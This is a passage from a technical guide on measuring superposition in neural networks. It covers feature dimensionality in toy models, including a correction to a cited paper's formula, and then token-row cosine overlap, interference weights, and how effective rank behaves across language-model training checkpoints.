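The individual overlaps help distinguish antipodal pairs from random directions. A feature in an antipodal pair has a cosine of −1 with its partner and is perpendicular to every other feature. Among 20 random directions in 20 dimensions, a feature has many moderate overlaps, and its closest neighbour typically has an absolute cosine a little under 0.5.

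Testing recovery is a stronger check, but the result depends on the decoder. Twenty random directions in 20 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear decoder can recover all 20 features, and the packing degree is 1. With 400 sparse features in 30 dimensions, a sparse solver may recover many of them even from an untrained W, because random matrices are a standard choice for that kind of recovery. Scoring the network's own output, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), shows what training has added, because that output is poor until the weights and bias have adapted to each other.

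The problem can last well beyond step 0 when features are rare. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) reproduced the toy model with 20 dimensions and 20 to 160 features, counting a feature as dedicated if its D was above 0.9 and as superposed if D was between 0.1 and 0.9. With 20 features, every feature should end up dedicated, but after 1,500 training steps about 8% of features counted as superposed at S = 0.95 and about 82% at S = 0.99. When Bal trained the same networks for 8,000 steps, all the features were dedicated and the loss was close to zero.

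This happened because the network was learning slowly and had not yet seen enough examples to separate the directions. A feature with S = 0.99 is active on one input in a hundred, so it appears as often in 1,500 steps as an always-active feature does in 15. In a network with both common and rare features, the common ones may reach their final D thousands of steps earlier. At a checkpoint in between, incomplete training of the rare features can be mistaken for dimension sharing caused by their rarity.

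Bal's case with equal numbers of features and dimensions is a useful control. It should have the same sparsity and number of training steps as the network under study. If the control still has features with D well below 1, a low D in the main network may be due to under-training. In that case, plotting D_i against the number of times feature i has been active, instead of the number of steps, makes common and rare features easier to compare.

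### A formula without its unit vector

The figure of 82% needs a further caution, because Bal's formula differs from the original. It reads

‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²,

with W_i in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues have the unit vector Ŵ_i. This quantity equals D_i divided by ‖W_i‖². The two agree when columns have length one, but the printed version is too high for shorter columns and too low for longer ones.

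One of Bal's test cases indicates that the calculations used the formula as printed, so the missing hat is probably not just a typing error. The test case has two perpendicular columns of length one and a third column whose two entries are both 10⁻⁶. Bal reports a D of exactly 1.0 for the third feature and concludes that D cannot show whether a feature's column is negligible. The printed formula does give 1.0, to within about two parts in a trillion. The original formula gives 2 × 10⁻¹², which correctly indicates that the feature is almost absent.

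At zero sparsity, Bal's table lists every feature as dedicated even when 160 features share 20 dimensions. The D_i can add up to at most 20, so at most 22 features can exceed 0.9. Seven of the 21 cells that Bal reports for networks with more features than dimensions break this limit. The printed formula explains the impossible cells at zero sparsity. On dense data the network learns a PCA-like solution in which WᵀW is a projection, so the squares in row i sum to ‖W_i‖². The printed formula then gives 1 for every feature, however many there are, while the original formula gives an average of 20/160 = 0.125.

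| Case | Original formula | Formula as Bal prints it |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair, columns of length 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon, columns of length 1.17 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Column with entries of 10⁻⁶ beside two of length 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 |
| 160 dense features in 20 dimensions, PCA solution | 0.125 on average | 1.0 |
| 160 features in 20 dimensions at S = 0.99 | about 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last row covers what Bal describes as a third regime, "diffuse sharing", alongside dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. All 160 features had a value of about 0.08, below the cut-off for being represented at all, but their columns had an average squared length of 1.40. Multiplying the two gives a D of about 0.11 under the original formula. The highest possible average is 0.125, so these features come close to filling the available dimensions, with nearly eight features to each. The original formula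 would have placed them just inside Bal's superposed category, and the low value can be explained without a new regime.

Bal's finding about under-training still holds after the correction. A network with 20 features and 20 dimensions can only reach zero loss if its columns are perpendicular and have length one, and then both formulas give 1. A random start gives about 0.51 under the original formula too, so an under-trained network will look superposed under either formula. The exact shares of 8% and 82% might change, because they come from networks whose columns had not yet reached their final lengths. Bal also observed that superposition sets in at higher sparsity when the network has four or eight times as many features as dimensions than when it has twice as many. That result depends on the impossible cells and would need recalculating.

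Anyone writing their own code can catch the error by doubling every entry of W, which leaves the original D_i unchanged but reduces the version without the unit vector to a quarter of its value. They can also check that the values sum to at most m. Recording ‖W_i‖² next to D_i is still useful, because even the original formula gives D = 1 for a very short column that is perpendicular to all the others.

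### When the network stores training examples

A correct formula still gives misleading results when the experimenter applies it to the wrong objects. Most of the toy networks described so far were trained on an unlimited supply of fresh inputs. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. They used 10,000 features and two dimensions, with S = 0.999, so about ten features were active in each example. They also rescaled every example to the same length.

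When T was small, the feature directions formed a disorderly scatter with small D. The activation vectors of the training examples, however, formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had memorised the examples by storing them as if each were a feature. Henighan and colleagues measured this with a data-point version of D:

D_X = ‖h_X‖² / Σ_Y (ĥ_X·h_Y)²,

where h_X = WX is the activation vector for example X, ĥ_X is the same vector at length one, and the sum runs over all T training examples. For a polygon in two dimensions it equals 2/T. Five memorised examples therefore have a D_X of 2/5, the same value as five features in a pentagon. Anyone looking only at the D_i of the features could conclude that the network had learned nothing orderly, or that it had packed its features extremely tightly.

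When T was large, the network stored five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The D_i of the five was noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the ignored features, whose columns are short but not zero, so thousands of tiny overlaps add up in the denominator. A small shortfall from an ideal fraction such as 2/5 is therefore expected when many features are weakly represented.

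Between the two regimes, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean shape, and the loss on new data rose before falling again. In the original experiments, the network began to store features at about T = 5,000. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same three regimes in a replication published with the study, but his networks began to store features at about T = 20,000, and neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. When he varied the sparsity in further experiments, networks with two dimensions switched to storing features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. At S = 0.999, this corresponds to about 10,000 examples, which is between the two results. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

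Jermyn also followed individual networks through training. With intermediate amounts of data, some briefly learned features and then lost them, so the features' D_i would be high only at checkpoints in the middle of the run. Another network was trained on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored that example together with four features, in place of a fifth feature. Duplicates in the training set can therefore lower a feature's D_i even when the feature occurs just as often.

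When a toy network sees the same examples repeatedly, researchers should compute D_X as well as D_i at each checkpoint. This adds little work because D_X requires only the activation vectors of the training examples. A high D_X with a low D_i points to memorisation. If D_i then rises for a few features while D_X falls for most examples, the network has switched from storing examples to storing features.

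## Measuring overlap between directions in a trained model

Because D_i works only in toy models, an experimenter studying a trained language model has to choose vectors that plausibly represent features, measure the angles between them at each checkpoint, and compare those angles with the angles between random vectors. The calculation is easy, but choosing the vectors and interpreting changes in the angles are harder.

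### What can stand in for a feature direction

The simplest stand-ins for feature directions are the rows of the unembedding matrix, or language model head, which turns the final activation vector h into one score, or logit, per token. The logit for token i is v_i·h, where v_i is the token's row. The rows come straight from the weights, so the experimenter doesn't need to run the model on any text, and each row belongs to the same token at every checkpoint. This choice assumes that each token is one feature. It leaves out features such as "this text is French", and it covers only the network's last step.

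The rows of the embedding matrix, which supply the vectors entering the first block, have similar advantages and limits. They are closer to the W_i of the toy model because the network writes along them, whereas it reads along the unembedding rows. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both purposes, but Pythia uses two, so the overlaps among the rows of each can change at different times during training.

A probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a chosen property in the activations. It works at any layer, but it needs labelled examples and assumes that the experimenter has chosen properties the network represents. Its weights form a reading direction, which can hide overlap. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the ideal probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the direction of "happy", however much the two feature directions overlap. Subtracting the average activation without the property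 from the average with it gives a better estimate of W_i, but only if other features are equally common in both groups. If passages about Christmas mention December more often, the estimate for "Christmas" will lean towards "December". With fewer probes than dimensions, the directions can all be perpendicular, so finding little overlap is weak evidence against superposition.

SAE decoder vectors, the directions in an SAE's dictionary, cover features that nobody has named. Using them to measure overlap relies on the SAE having found the network's own features, which needs separate checks. An SAE can also split one feature among several latents with nearly parallel vectors, which raises the measured overlap even if the network has not changed.

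### The mean, the maximum and the Welch bounds

Let c_ij be the cosine between vectors i and j. The two standard summaries are the mean squared cosine,

Q = Σ_{i≠j} c_ij² / (d(d − 1)),

and the coherence μ, which is the largest |c_ij| over all pairs. When d is greater than m, neither can be zero. The matrix of all the cosines has d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are non-zero. Their squares have the smallest total when the m eigenvalues are equal, so the squared entries of the matrix add up to at least d²/m. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

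Q ≥ (d − m) / (m(d − 1)) and μ ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

The second bound follows from the first because the largest squared cosine cannot be smaller than the average. Both are named after Lloyd Welch, who published on the problem in 1974. Vectors reach the first bound if they spread evenly over all m dimensions. To reach the second, every pair must also have the same absolute cosine, which is possible only if d is at most m(m + 1)/2.

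Pythia-70M has about 50,000 tokens and a width of 512, which gives these values:

| Quantity | If every pair met the Welch bound | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine | 0.00193 | 0.00195 |
| Largest absolute cosine | 0.044 | about 0.27 |
| Mean absolute cosine | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Standard deviation of absolute cosines | 0 | 0.027 |

Random directions have a mean squared cosine of 1/512, only about 1% above the minimum. Even if training arranged the tokens as well as geometry allows, this average would barely change, so it cannot be used to distinguish a well-packed layer from an untrained one. It is also a poor measure of the number of features, since doubling the vocabulary to 100,000 would raise the minimum only to 0.00194. Once d is much larger than m, Q depends almost entirely on how evenly the vectors spread over the dimensions. The mean absolute cosine is even less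 suitable, because it would rise if the packing improved.

The coherence can change more, but a single pair out of 1.25 billion determines its value for the whole vocabulary. That pair could be two spellings of one word.

The tail of the distribution, where pairs have large cosines, is more informative than Q. Suppose training gives each token a cosine of 0.5 with ten related tokens, such as other forms of the same word. Q increases by less than 3%, from 0.00195 to 0.00200. But a typical token's largest absolute cosine with any other token rises from about 0.19 to 0.5, and the share of pairs above 0.2 rises from 5 to about 200 in a million. Training can also shorten the tail. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained toy networks close to convergence on features that were each active on one input in a thousand, and found an upper limit on the overlaps.

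### Shared components and centring

When Q rises well above 1/m, the usual reason is that the vectors have acquired a component in common. Suppose each vector has a share s of its squared length along one common direction and is otherwise random. Then

Q ≈ s² + (1 − s)² / (m − 1).

With m = 512, a share of 10% raises Q to 0.0116, six times the random value, even though no token has moved closer to any particular other token.

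Language model training tends to produce such a component. According to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the loss at each prediction pulls the correct token's unembedding row towards h and pushes every other row away from h, so many rows drift in the same directions. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of under-trained tokens, reports very similar rows in some of Google's Gemma models. The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the anisotropy of six large models' embeddings, meaning how strongly the vectors favour a few directions, and reports about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next-highest model. A difference that large would hide a 1% improvement in packing.

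Centring removes the common component by subtracting the average row from every row before calculating the cosines. For unembedding rows, this can change the cosines but not the model's predictions. Subtracting a vector a from every row subtracts the same number, a·h, from every logit, and softmax converts the logits to the same probabilities when they all shift by the same amount.

That argument fails for embedding rows and SAE decoder vectors, because a component they share enters the activations, where later layers can respond to it. It makes sense to plot both the raw and the centred cosines for these vectors. Some researchers also remove the first few principal components, which in word embeddings mostly reflect word frequency. This is riskier because a direction common to many vectors may be a real feature, and removing a different number of components at each checkpoint would change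 the curve even if the overlap stayed the same.

Even after centring, tokens that rarely occur in the training text can distort the tail of the overlap distribution. These tokens are almost never the correct next token, so their rows receive mostly the same gradient updates and can end up close together. Plotting them separately keeps this cluster from being mistaken for a change in the rest of the vocabulary.

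### Measurements on released models and checkpoints

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlap in the language model heads of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each row to length one, computed the absolute cosine for every pair of tokens, and calculated the mean square from the mean and variance of these values. They do not describe any centring. The mean squared cosine fell roughly as 1/m, but they did not fit a line because the points were so scattered.

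Liu and colleagues concluded that language models are in "strong superposition", which they define as representing all features, with overlapping directions. Their evidence was that every token's row has a non-zero length and that tokens far outnumber dimensions. But both are also true of a randomly initialised head, and random rows follow the 1/m pattern too. The results are compatible with superposition in trained models, but they can't show that training produced it. They used only released weights and did not study training steps, although they expected changes in the angles to matter for how loss falls during training.

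They also fitted the part of the loss that depends on model width m and found that it fell as about 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m scaling in their toy networks. Overlap would explain this, but Shi and colleagues point out that no one has yet established the mechanism in language models.

Liu and colleagues used a better way to detect packing in toy networks. They took features whose vectors were longer than one, mostly the frequent ones, and compared the variance of their absolute cosines with that of random vectors. When features had similar frequencies, the variance was mostly below the random value, meaning the vectors were more evenly spaced than random ones. When frequencies were very unequal, it could be higher. Features with shorter vectors overlapped more. The same comparison can be made at every checkpoint of a language model, using centred rows and treating common and rare tokens separately.

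Some studies have followed embedding or unembedding matrices through training, using measures related to overlap. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tracks the singular values of Pythia's heads, which measure how far the rows extend along each of m perpendicular directions. They became progressively more equal until they were almost uniform, and then one suddenly grew much larger than the rest, at roughly the time performance stopped improving. Larger models were more stable and had no clear trend. If all rows have similar lengths, Q is approximately

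Σ_k σ_k⁴ / (Σ_k σ_k²)²,

where σ_k are the singular values. Uniform values therefore put Q near 1/m, where it also stands in an untrained model, and one dominant value pushes it up. A late rise in the raw cosines of a small Pythia model could easily pass for growing superposition when one direction has simply taken over.

He and colleagues found a much earlier change. They fitted a sparse dictionary to the centred and rescaled unembedding rows at 32 checkpoints, and looked for the period when several kinds of change coincided. In three Pythia models, this period ran from about step 512 to step 1,600. Over the same steps, linear classifiers became able to identify broad word categories, such as animal nouns, from the rows. Related tokens may well move closer together at this stage because the model has learned that they behave alike, rather than because it is short of dimensions.

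The timing also depends on the optimiser. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix, which was a quarter, one or four times the normal rate. The matrix developed earlier at higher rates, with little effect on the final loss. The time at which unembedding overlaps change may therefore be weak evidence about the features in earlier layers.

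Angles between activations differ from angles between feature directions. Two activation vectors can be similar because the same features are active in both, even if all the feature directions are perpendicular. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that activation anisotropy at the internal layers of several language models grew during training and then levelled off.

### When overlap does harm

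Suppose a later part of the network reads feature i along a direction v_i. The result is

v_i·h = (v_i·W_i)x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·W_j)x_j.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The cosines between feature directions depend only on W, but the damage from interference also depends on which features are active together, on v_i, and on how the network uses the result.

The two directions in W = [1, −1] have a cosine of −1 however often their features are active together, but co-activation affects how well a decoder can recover the features. If each feature takes the value 1 on 10% of inputs and the two are never active together, a ReLU decoder recovers both perfectly. If they are independent, the decoder's R² is 0.89, as before. If they are always active together, h is always zero and no decoder can recover either.

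In trained toy networks, the overlap between two features' directions depends partly on whether the features are active together. Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, with features from only one set active on any input. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within them, and included very large negative values. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied co-activation among four features in two dimensions while holding each feature's frequency and values fixed. The two networks had nearly the same loss, about 0.580, but distributed their overlap differently, so a change in which pairs overlap may not appear in the loss.

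A well-chosen reading direction can avoid interference. If "cat" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.5, reading "cat" along its own direction adds half the value of "happy", but the ideal probe for "cat" adds none of it and keeps 87% of the "cat" signal. He and colleagues showed that the reading direction matters in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's own unembedding matrix scored "is" above the correct "are". Applying the final checkpoint's matrix to the same activation vector reversed the order.

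A ReLU makes the sign and the bias matter too. In this table, feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 is inactive, and both directions have length one:

| Cosine | Reading vectors | Bias | Output for feature 1 | Output for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | W₁ and W₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | W₁ and W₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | W₁ and W₂ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2W₁ and 2W₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared cosine is 0.25 in every row, but the false signal appears in only one. The solution in the last row works for features that are either 0 or 1, but would distort a feature with intermediate values.

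Positive overlap can even help, as it did with "December" and "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues also considered a linear network whose d features are so correlated that their values vary along at most m directions. The optimal network reconstructs every feature, and the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖W_i‖²)x_i, the part of the signal that the feature's own short vector doesn't supply. A penalty on large weights encourages this kind of overlap, so a growing tail of positive cosines may reflect that penalty and correlated words.

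The sign of each cosine is therefore worth keeping, but signed totals need care. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions to withstand deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. In a test with 30 strong and 70 weak features, the networks dropped the weak ones, and Elimadi reports negative total overlap for the features they kept and positive overlap for those they dropped. However, the printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 dimensions with each other. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW. The dropped features also had vectors shorter than 0.01, and scaling them to length one gives any noise in them the same weight as a real feature. Checking that the overlap matrix has one row per feature and leaving out very short vectors avoids both problems.

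### Weighting overlap by co-activation

A simple correction gives more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. If p_ij is the share of inputs on which both i and j are active, the weighted mean is

Q_co = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij c_ij² / Σ_{i≠j} p_ij.

For random directions chosen independently of the data, Q_co/Q should be close to 1. A ratio below 1 means that the overlap falls mainly on features that are rarely active together. A ratio above 1 means that features active together tend to share directions. This may be harmful, or it may help, as in the example of correlated words, so a recovery test is needed to tell which. For token rows, co-occurrence in a set of passages can give a rough estimate of p_ij. The passages should be the same for every checkpoint so that only the cosines can change the ratio.

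Q_co still ignores the reading direction and the false signals that reach an inactive feature. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have studied measures closer to the network's actual computation. Olah and colleagues treated each entry of WᵀW as a weight connecting one feature to another, and measured how the loss changed when they deleted it. Interference weights are those whose removal lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Since testing every weight is expensive, they also tried cheaper scores, including the weight's size, its average effect, and a version that gives more credit for effects on strongly active targets. One way to compute an average effect is

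(v_i·W_j) · E[x_j · 1(x_i > 0)],

where 1(x_i > 0) is 1 when feature i is active and 0 otherwise. In a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off on size could separate them. The cheap scores looked more promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss than for finding every useful one. The researchers described the work as preliminary and asked readers to place low confidence in it.

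Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the idea to a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 4,096 tokens. They expanded it into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. One group of weights consists of dot products between embedding and unembedding rows, the v_i·W_j of the formula above. The largest of these weights from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight could only do harm. But its effect on the output was about a thousand times smaller than the effect of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the network outweighed it.

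Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the model. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and the weights with the most effect were overwhelmingly helpful. A large dot product between two directions is therefore poor evidence of harm, even when the experimenter knows which tokens the directions stand for. Turner and colleagues analysed only the final checkpoint, so their results do not show whether harmful weights become more or less common during training. It would be practical to test this on weights that lead directly to the logits, because measuring how their deletion affects the loss takes little compute.

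## Measuring effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many of a layer's m dimensions the activations spread over. It can be calculated from the activations alone, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose directions to compare. Calculating it at many checkpoints takes little compute.

### From activations to a number

The calculation at each checkpoint has five steps:

1. Run the fixed text through the model and record N activation vectors h at one layer.
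2. Subtract their average, h̄, from each of them.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ, which has m rows and m columns.
4. Find its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_m. Each is the variance of the activations along one of m perpendicular directions, the principal components. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get that direction's share of the variance, p_i.
5. Compute R = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

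If k directions have equal shares and the others have none, R equals k. R reaches its maximum, m, when all directions have equal variance. Machine learning papers often call this measure RankMe. Some RankMe code replaces the eigenvalues of C with the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues and give a higher R.

The participation ratio, 1/Σ p_i², also equals k when k directions have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so the participation ratio never exceeds R. The decay exponent α, found by fitting λ_i ∝ i^(−α), describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. A larger α means the variance is more concentrated.

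Suppose a layer has four dimensions with variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the total variance are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy of these shares is 0.250 + 3(0.230) = 0.940, so R = e^0.940 = 2.56. The participation ratio is 1/(0.49 + 0.03) = 1.92. If the shares were computed from singular values instead of variances, R would be 3.58, so studies that use different versions are not directly comparable.

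The measures differ more at realistic widths:

| Eigenvalues | Width | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (α = 0) | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Proportional to 1/i (α = 1) | 2,048 | 281 | 41 |
| Proportional to 1/i (α = 1) | 512 | 117 | 28 |
| One direction with 93% of the variance, the rest equal | 2,048 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The middle rows have the same exponent but different effective ranks, so α is more convenient for comparing models of different widths. No power law fits the last row. The α fitted to that row depends heavily on whether the fit includes the largest eigenvalue, so the range of the fit has to stay the same at every checkpoint.

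### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues computed effective rank and α for OLMo-2 1B and 7B and for Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Their text came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They used the last token of each passage because its activation vector determines the next prediction and can draw on the whole passage. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

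- Warm-up: effective rank fell rapidly while the learning rate was still rising. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B generated repetitive text that ignored its context.
- Expansion, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking": effective rank rose two- to threefold.
- Compression, or "compression-seeking": effective rank fell again as variance became concentrated in the largest principal components.

They linked the expansion to memorising short phrases. They compared the probabilities that the Pythia models and an n-gram model gave to the answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. An n-gram model predicts each token from how often short sequences occur in the training text, and nearly 90% of the sequences it matched here were at most five tokens long. The correlation between the two models' probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.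 TriviaQA accuracy improved mostly during compression, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

In six models, SciQ accuracy was higher at checkpoints with lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective rank was rising, so the sign of the correlation depends on which checkpoints are included. Two quantities that both change steadily during training can also correlate strongly without either affecting the other. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

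In a preliminary test, they removed some principal components from the activations and remeasured SciQ accuracy. Pythia-1B scored 0.838 originally, 0.849 without its ten largest components, and 0.225 with only those ten. Guessing among the four options would give 0.25. Keeping the fifty largest raised the score only to 0.318, and the five other models they tested showed the same pattern.

Removing ten components from Pythia-1B leaves 2,038, while keeping ten leaves only ten, so the comparison doesn't establish how many dimensions the task needs. It does show that a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance, because the model answered just as well without the largest components, which have the most influence on R.

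Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The common classes separated first, and then the representation expanded. When the rare classes began to separate, the classifier encoded them mostly along the direction that already had the most variance, and effective rank fell. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the classifier had nearly as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy.

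Effective rank kept changing after pretraining in an 8B model based on Llama 3.1. It rose during fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Later measurements

Song and colleagues found a similarly shaped curve across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, using the participation ratio. They measured how each document's tokens varied around that document's average, then took medians over 96 documents and the deeper half of the layers. The participation ratio dropped sharply, recovered, and fell again late in training. The network is 2,048 dimensions wide, but the ratio's median over the checkpoints from step 6,000 onwards was 79, and its value at the last checkpoint was 27.

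The late fall in participation ratio may involve very few dimensions. If the ratio is 79 and one new direction takes up 17% of the variance, the ratio falls to 27 even if nothing else changes. Li and colleagues measured the same training run, so the agreement suggests that the shape doesn't depend on the exact measure, but it is weak evidence about other runs.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models of 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens each and measured effective rank in the same way as Li and colleagues. One model started from random weights, and the other three had first trained on symbolic data such as logical derivations. Effective rank rose early in training and fell later, though the timing and size of the change varied between layers. They do not report an initial collapse, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps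 and could have missed a short one.

The collapse may depend on starting from random weights. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a randomly initialised model trained on time series collapsed to a low effective rank in nearly every layer. A model already trained on language seemed to skip this stage. Its middle layers gained effective rank while its early and late layers lost some.

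Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, found that the effective rank of the last layer fell rapidly under ordinary next-token training. They describe the decline as monotonic, which conflicts with the expansion that Li and colleagues reported. They used all the tokens in a mini-batch, whereas Li and colleagues used only last tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

Researchers also disagree about whether a low effective rank is harmful. Zhang and colleagues consider it a sign of degenerate representations. They added a training objective that kept effective rank higher, and a 9B model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro rose by 5.7 percentage points. But among the models Cheng and colleagues trained, the one that started with logic had the lowest effective rank later in training and the highest average accuracy on 17 language tasks (87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the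 model that started from random weights). A model's effective rank is therefore weak evidence of how good it is. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares 108 trained models and reaches a similar conclusion about the effective rank of the unembedding matrix.

### Why effective rank does not measure superposition

Effective rank cannot exceed m, whereas the packing degree is informative only when a layer holds more than m features. If the features are independent, the covariance matrix is

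C = Σ_i Var(x_i) W_iW_iᵀ.

Suppose a layer with 30 dimensions stores 30 features along perpendicular directions of length one, all with variance v. Its covariance C is vI, where I is the identity matrix. If the layer instead stores 400 such features, with their directions spread evenly over the 30 dimensions, C becomes (400/30)vI, or about 13.3vI. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum removes the factor of 13.3, so in both cases every p_i is 1/30, the effective rank and participation ratio are 30, and α is 0. Yet if the features are sparse enough for a decoder to recover them, the layer holds about 13.3 features per dimension in the second case, compared with one in the first.

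Effective rank doesn't distinguish the two layers because it is computed from the covariance matrix, which contains only variances and pairwise correlations. Their activations differ in other ways that an SAE can use, such as how often they take extreme values along particular directions.

Effective rank can also change while the overlap between features stays the same. Suppose the 30 features stay perpendicular, but during training the variance of 15 of them grows to ten times that of the others. Effective rank falls from 30 to about 20, even though the features still don't interfere with each other.

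In Li and colleagues' small classifier, effective rank fell while the number of classes the network could separate increased. A fall in effective rank is therefore compatible with more superposition, less superposition or none at all.

Effective rank, R, is still useful as an estimate of how many dimensions the activations use. Features-per-dimension ratios usually divide by the layer's width, which stays constant during training. If the activations occupy only part of the layer, dividing by R gives a better idea of how crowded that part is. The effective number of features, F, comes from applying the same entropy formula to SAE latents, so F/R is a natural ratio to plot.

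Anything that distorts R also distorts F/R. If F stayed constant and R were Song and colleagues' participation ratio, the fall in R from 79 to 27 would almost triple F/R, even though a single growing direction could have caused that fall. R may also understate the space available, since the SciQ test showed that directions with little variance can carry useful information. Plotting F, R and F/m alongside F/R shows which quantity has changed.

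### Large activations, token choice, centring and sample size

Many language models produce "massive activations", which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction.

If the largest direction has a share s of the variance, and R_rest is the effective rank of the remaining directions, then

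R = e^H(s) · R_rest^(1−s), where H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

R_rest cannot exceed m − 1, so s alone sets a ceiling on R. The next table gives the shares Delisle and Tan measured in Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, and the ceiling each share implies.

| Activations | Share of the largest direction | Highest possible effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, untrained | about 4% | about 700 |
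| Layer 4, trained | 93% | 2 |
| Layer 11 (the last), trained | 64% | 21 |
| After the final normalisation, trained | 6% | about 650 |

At layer 4, the ceiling falls from about 700 to 2 during training, whatever happens to the features. The term "last-layer activations" is ambiguous, and the last two rows show that the result depends heavily on whether the experimenter records the activations before or after the final normalisation.

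*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that massive activations in early and late layers of Pythia models grew for the first 60,000 steps and then declined. That could make effective rank fall and later recover even if the features stayed the same.

Excluding the first token of each passage solves the problem only in some models. In the middle layer of GPT-2, it reduced the largest direction's share from 97% to 4%, but in Pythia-1.4B the share fell only from 96% to 92%. At 92%, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1.2. Song and colleagues' value of 27 for the same model comes from different text and layers, and also from their stricter filtering of early positions and outliers.

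Passage length also affects the measurement. Delisle and Tan found that at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the largest direction accounted for 88% of the variance with 128-token chunks of text and 33% with 2,049-token contexts.

Filtering can still leave outliers, so it helps to plot s and R_rest next to R at every checkpoint. Both can be computed from eigenvalues the experimenter already has. If R changes but R_rest stays the same, the change comes from the largest direction. R_rest should not replace R, because the largest direction may represent a real feature.

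Centring does not remove massive activations, because they occur at only some tokens and therefore add variance. Centring is still necessary, because otherwise the average activation vector acts as an extra direction. Suppose the centred activations have an effective rank of 200. If the average vector accounts for half of the mean squared length and is perpendicular to the other variation, leaving it in reduces the effective rank to 2 × √200, or about 28. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) reports 13 training runs in which image models were getting worse. Effective rank rose in all 13 without centring but in only 11 with it.

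Effective rank also varies with depth, which is another reason to keep the layer fixed. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports this variation in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models.

Small samples make R too low. If activations vary equally in all m dimensions, the true effective rank is m, but N independent vectors give an estimate of about m·e^(−m/2N), as long as N is at least m. For a layer 2,048 dimensions wide, the estimate is 61% of the true value with 2,048 vectors and 93% with 15,000. At OLMo-2 7B's width of 4,096, it is 87% with 15,000 vectors. The error is smaller when a few directions hold most of the variance, so a small sample lowers the peak of an expansion more than the low values on either side of it.

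## Scoring how polysemantic neurons are

Rotating all of a layer's activations together, as in the 45° example with two features, changes how individual neurons respond but not how much the features overlap. Neuron scores therefore measure how features align with the neurons' axes, which matters only in layers where those axes are special.

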